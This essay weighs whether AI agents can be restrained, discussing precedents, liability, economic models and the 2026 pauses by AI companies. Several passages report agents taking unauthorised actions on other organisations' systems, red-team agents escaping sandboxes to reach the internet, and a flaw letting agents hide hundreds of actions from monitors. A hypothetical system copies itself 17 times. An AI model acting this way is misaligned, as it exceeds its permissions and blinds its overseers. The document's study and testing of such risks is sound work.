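Developers can agree with the inequality and still disagree about $\Delta p$. Suppose ten companies could build the agent, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of judging the risk acceptable. The chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. The agent may therefore be built even if nine of the companies decline, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise.

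### Technologies that people have held back

Grace's essay also lists a variety of valuable technologies that people slowed down or gave up for safety or ethical reasons.

| Technology | What happened | How agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, then resumed under safety rules | Companies already earn billions from agents |
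| Vaccines against strep A bacteria | US regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Developers don't need a regulator's approval to test or sell most agents |
| Nuclear power | Many countries stopped building plants, while France and others continued | Power plants are easy to find, and other fuels produce the same electricity |
| Editing embryos that become children | Almost nobody does it, and China imprisoned a scientist who did | The benefits take decades to appear, and moral objections are much stronger |

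Grace points out that countries barely pursue embryo editing, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. So it isn't true that somebody always builds a valuable technology. But a country that edited embryos today would wait twenty years for the first of those children to start work, whereas a company can put an agent to work in an afternoon. Rivals therefore have far less reason to hurry with embryo editing than with agents.

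Companies were already selling nuclear power when public opposition to it grew, just as they are already selling agents. High costs, as well as safety concerns, limited its growth. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, but whether agents have equally good substitutes depends on the task. A narrow program can replace an agent for predicting protein shapes, but a company that gave up coding agents would have to go back to paying programmers for the same work.

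The pause on recombinant DNA research is probably the closest parallel to what AI companies did in 2026. The scientists doing the research called for the pause themselves, and it was short and ended with rules for continuing. They changed when and how they did the work but kept the same aim, and within ten years companies were selling human insulin made with the technique.

Grace collected examples of restraint but did not count the technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so her list can't be used to estimate how likely restraint is. It does refute the idea that restraint never happens, and the strongest claim about agents depends on that idea.

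### Liability and insurance

A government can make agents less attractive without banning them by making companies pay for the harm their agents do. If an agent saves a shop $3 on each refund but wrongly pays out $100 in one case out of twenty, the expected loss is $5 per refund. If the agent's seller had to cover that loss, it would either improve the agent or add a human check.

Liability works less well for disasters. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion a year from an agent that has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so a developer that had to pay for all of it wouldn't sell the agent. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so its expected payment is only $0.5 billion a year and the agent looks profitable. Governments could require insurance, as they do for drivers, so that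 the developer pays for some of the risk in advance. No private insurer could pay $10 trillion either, so the government would have to cover the rest or refuse to allow the agent.

Courts also have to find out who is responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who lets an AI system improve a slow internet connection. The system starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can tell which system authorised this, and some of the systems involved no longer exist.

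They propose that the law tie every action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. They don't think this is enough, because an agent may do harm without telling any human. So they also propose "A-corps", companies that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property and lose it if a court ruled against the company. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they discuss legal mandates.

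An A-corp would accommodate agents by giving them a recognised legal form. Ordinary liability would mostly change which agents companies sell and how closely people supervise them. It could keep a particular agent off the market if the seller could trace and price the harm, but companies would still have an incentive to build a safer one.

### The price of abstaining and of waiting

Governments that could stop agents would still have to decide whether it was worth the cost. Sytsma's model compares an economy where AI only assists people with one where agents join the workforce. He calculated that the assist-only economy would have to offer extra value equal to between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to be as good as the agent economy through 2045, depending on how much a planner dislikes risk. He calls this threshold relatively modest.

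The lower figure is for the most cautious planner. Agents' largest benefits come from a minority of runs with explosive growth, and a cautious planner gives those runs little weight. The model leaves out catastrophes, so they don't explain the lower figure. For such a planner, AI that only assists would need to provide about $32 trillion of other benefits, scaled to the US economy in 2025.

Those benefits could include a lower risk of catastrophe. Suppose a society would give up 100 years of GDP to avoid a catastrophe. Forgoing agents would then be worthwhile if they raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, Sytsma's threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, and the range in this example would become 2.4 to 7.7 points. Because his estimates are an upper bound on agents' economic benefits,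 a smaller increase in risk might be enough to justify forgoing agents.

Sytsma also estimates the benefit of agents becoming able to replicate themselves one year earlier. The median is about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 20 and 380 per cent. Each month is worth about 5 per cent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. For the most cautious planner, a one-year delay therefore costs about half as much as forgoing agents until 2045, and for the least cautious about a fifth as much.

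The 60 per cent figure doesn't measure the value of being a year ahead of China, because the model contains one economy and no rivals. A country that abstained while others built agents could lose power as well as income, and might still suffer from accidents with those agents. Sytsma's numbers are a reason to want an agreement, but they don't make one easier to reach. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as a coordination failure, in which groups can't act together even when they all see the problem.

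### What changed in 2026

During 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly took actions that no one had authorised, sometimes on other organisations' computers. The reactions to these incidents are the best recent test of whether anyone can restrain the development of agents.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask for an end to agents.

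In August Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September Amodei called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Other chief executives also called for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", which suggests that an international agreement would be hard to reach.

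OpenAI's September pause followed within days. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' behaviour. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

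The US government did not turn any of this into law. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as "self-policing" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The US and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit development.

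#### The pace or the aim

Companies continued to launch or develop agents while they slowed other work.

| Period | What a company held back | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI's training of its most capable models | Launched agents for ongoing responsibilities on 29 September |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for using computers at scale |
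| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Continued smaller research and development |

In November, within about two months of deciding to withhold the earlier model, OpenAI released a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its place. Infobae reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, which means it can speed up AI research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer.

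Anthropic's delay is longer, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company wants the time to protect its models better and improve their alignment (making them behave as intended). It has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. It may delay pretraining further if the improvements aren't sufficient by January. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

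A pause could be undesirable but still feasible, and people who think it undesirable have less reason to find out whether it is feasible. The events of 2026 show that companies can slow down even when no law requires it and their rivals continue. But none of those companies tried to give up agents, so this isn't evidence that they would.

OpenAI's plans for the longer term are similar. The November statement proposes limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, but says it is "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. It suggests setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

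$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity measures what a model has learned, and it doesn't change when someone adds tools and a loop. A limit based on perplexity alone would treat a chatbot and an agent built on the same model identically, and could restrict a non-agentic predictor more than a weaker agent. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it wants developers to show that they can monitor a model before they pass the first threshold. That requirement might affect agents more, because people have to monitor their actions as well as their answers.

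### Limits short of a ban

Developers and governments can restrict agents without ruling them out, by limiting what agents work on, how long they run and what they may do without asking. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the clearest proposals of this kind. It divides systems into levels according to how much control people hand over to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between options, calls tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest, it can write and run new code without limits set by people.

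They argue that the risks to people rise with each level, because an error that a person might have caught can spread through later actions. They would stop before the top level and keep some human control. As a precedent, they cite false warnings of a Soviet missile attack, which people checked against other sources before acting.

The proposal's line between acceptable and unacceptable agents is hard to draw in practice. Coding agents already write and run code, usually in a restricted environment. If that restriction is enough to keep them below the top level, the proposal permits most agents now on sale. If it isn't, the proposal would ban a product that earns billions. In the first case, companies would also face much less competitive pressure to reject the proposal, because they could still sell agents.

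#### Permissions

OpenAI limits what "dots", the agents it launched in September, can do without permission. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), a dot checks with the user before important actions, but it has its own computer in the cloud, can run around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In December the company extended dots to subscribers on its $20 plan and to more users in Europe.

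Limits like this can be cheap. In the earlier example, having a person approve all 30 actions in a task cost $30. If only one action is hard to undo, approving just that one costs $1 and preserves almost all of the agent's economic advantage. But the agent or its developer has to decide which actions are important. OpenAI says dots have become less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. This saves time, but an old permission may not suit a new situation.

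#### Scope and waiting periods

Other limits apply inside the companies. When OpenAI resumed training in October, it blocked internet access. Anthropic now requires some of its most sensitive models to run only on computers with tightly restricted access. GPT-6.2 Astra also has stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which OpenAI admits prevent some legitimate research.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it won't use the model for research aimed at making the next one more capable, but it can use it for safety and security work if it has judged that internal use is safe. Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, for models much more capable than earlier ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he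 distinguishes AI that helps researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement.

The effect of waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it makes research $k$ times faster, and researchers continue with the old model during a wait of $w$ days. If the work takes longer than the wait, the extra delay is

$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

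A 90-day wait before using a new model that doubles the speed of research delays its successor by 45 days. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the delay is 81 days. Anthropic's 14-day trial would delay the successor by only 7 days if the model doubled the speed of research. The limit therefore has little effect while AI helps modestly, but a much larger effect if AI takes over the research.

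This is the closest any leading company has come to restricting an aim. But it only postpones the near-complete automation of research, the most valuable use of agents in Sytsma's model, and it does not restrict the sale of agents to customers.

#### Whether the limits hold

A limit on an agent's permissions works only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI tested its restrictions by having teams of agents attack them, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. In a separate review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all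 the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. It adds that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Companies can also remove limits they chose for themselves. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants authorities to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous model, as they can ground an aircraft or refuse to approve a drug. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Such a law would weaken the fourth premise considerably within the United States, but as of early December 2026 it was still a proposal.
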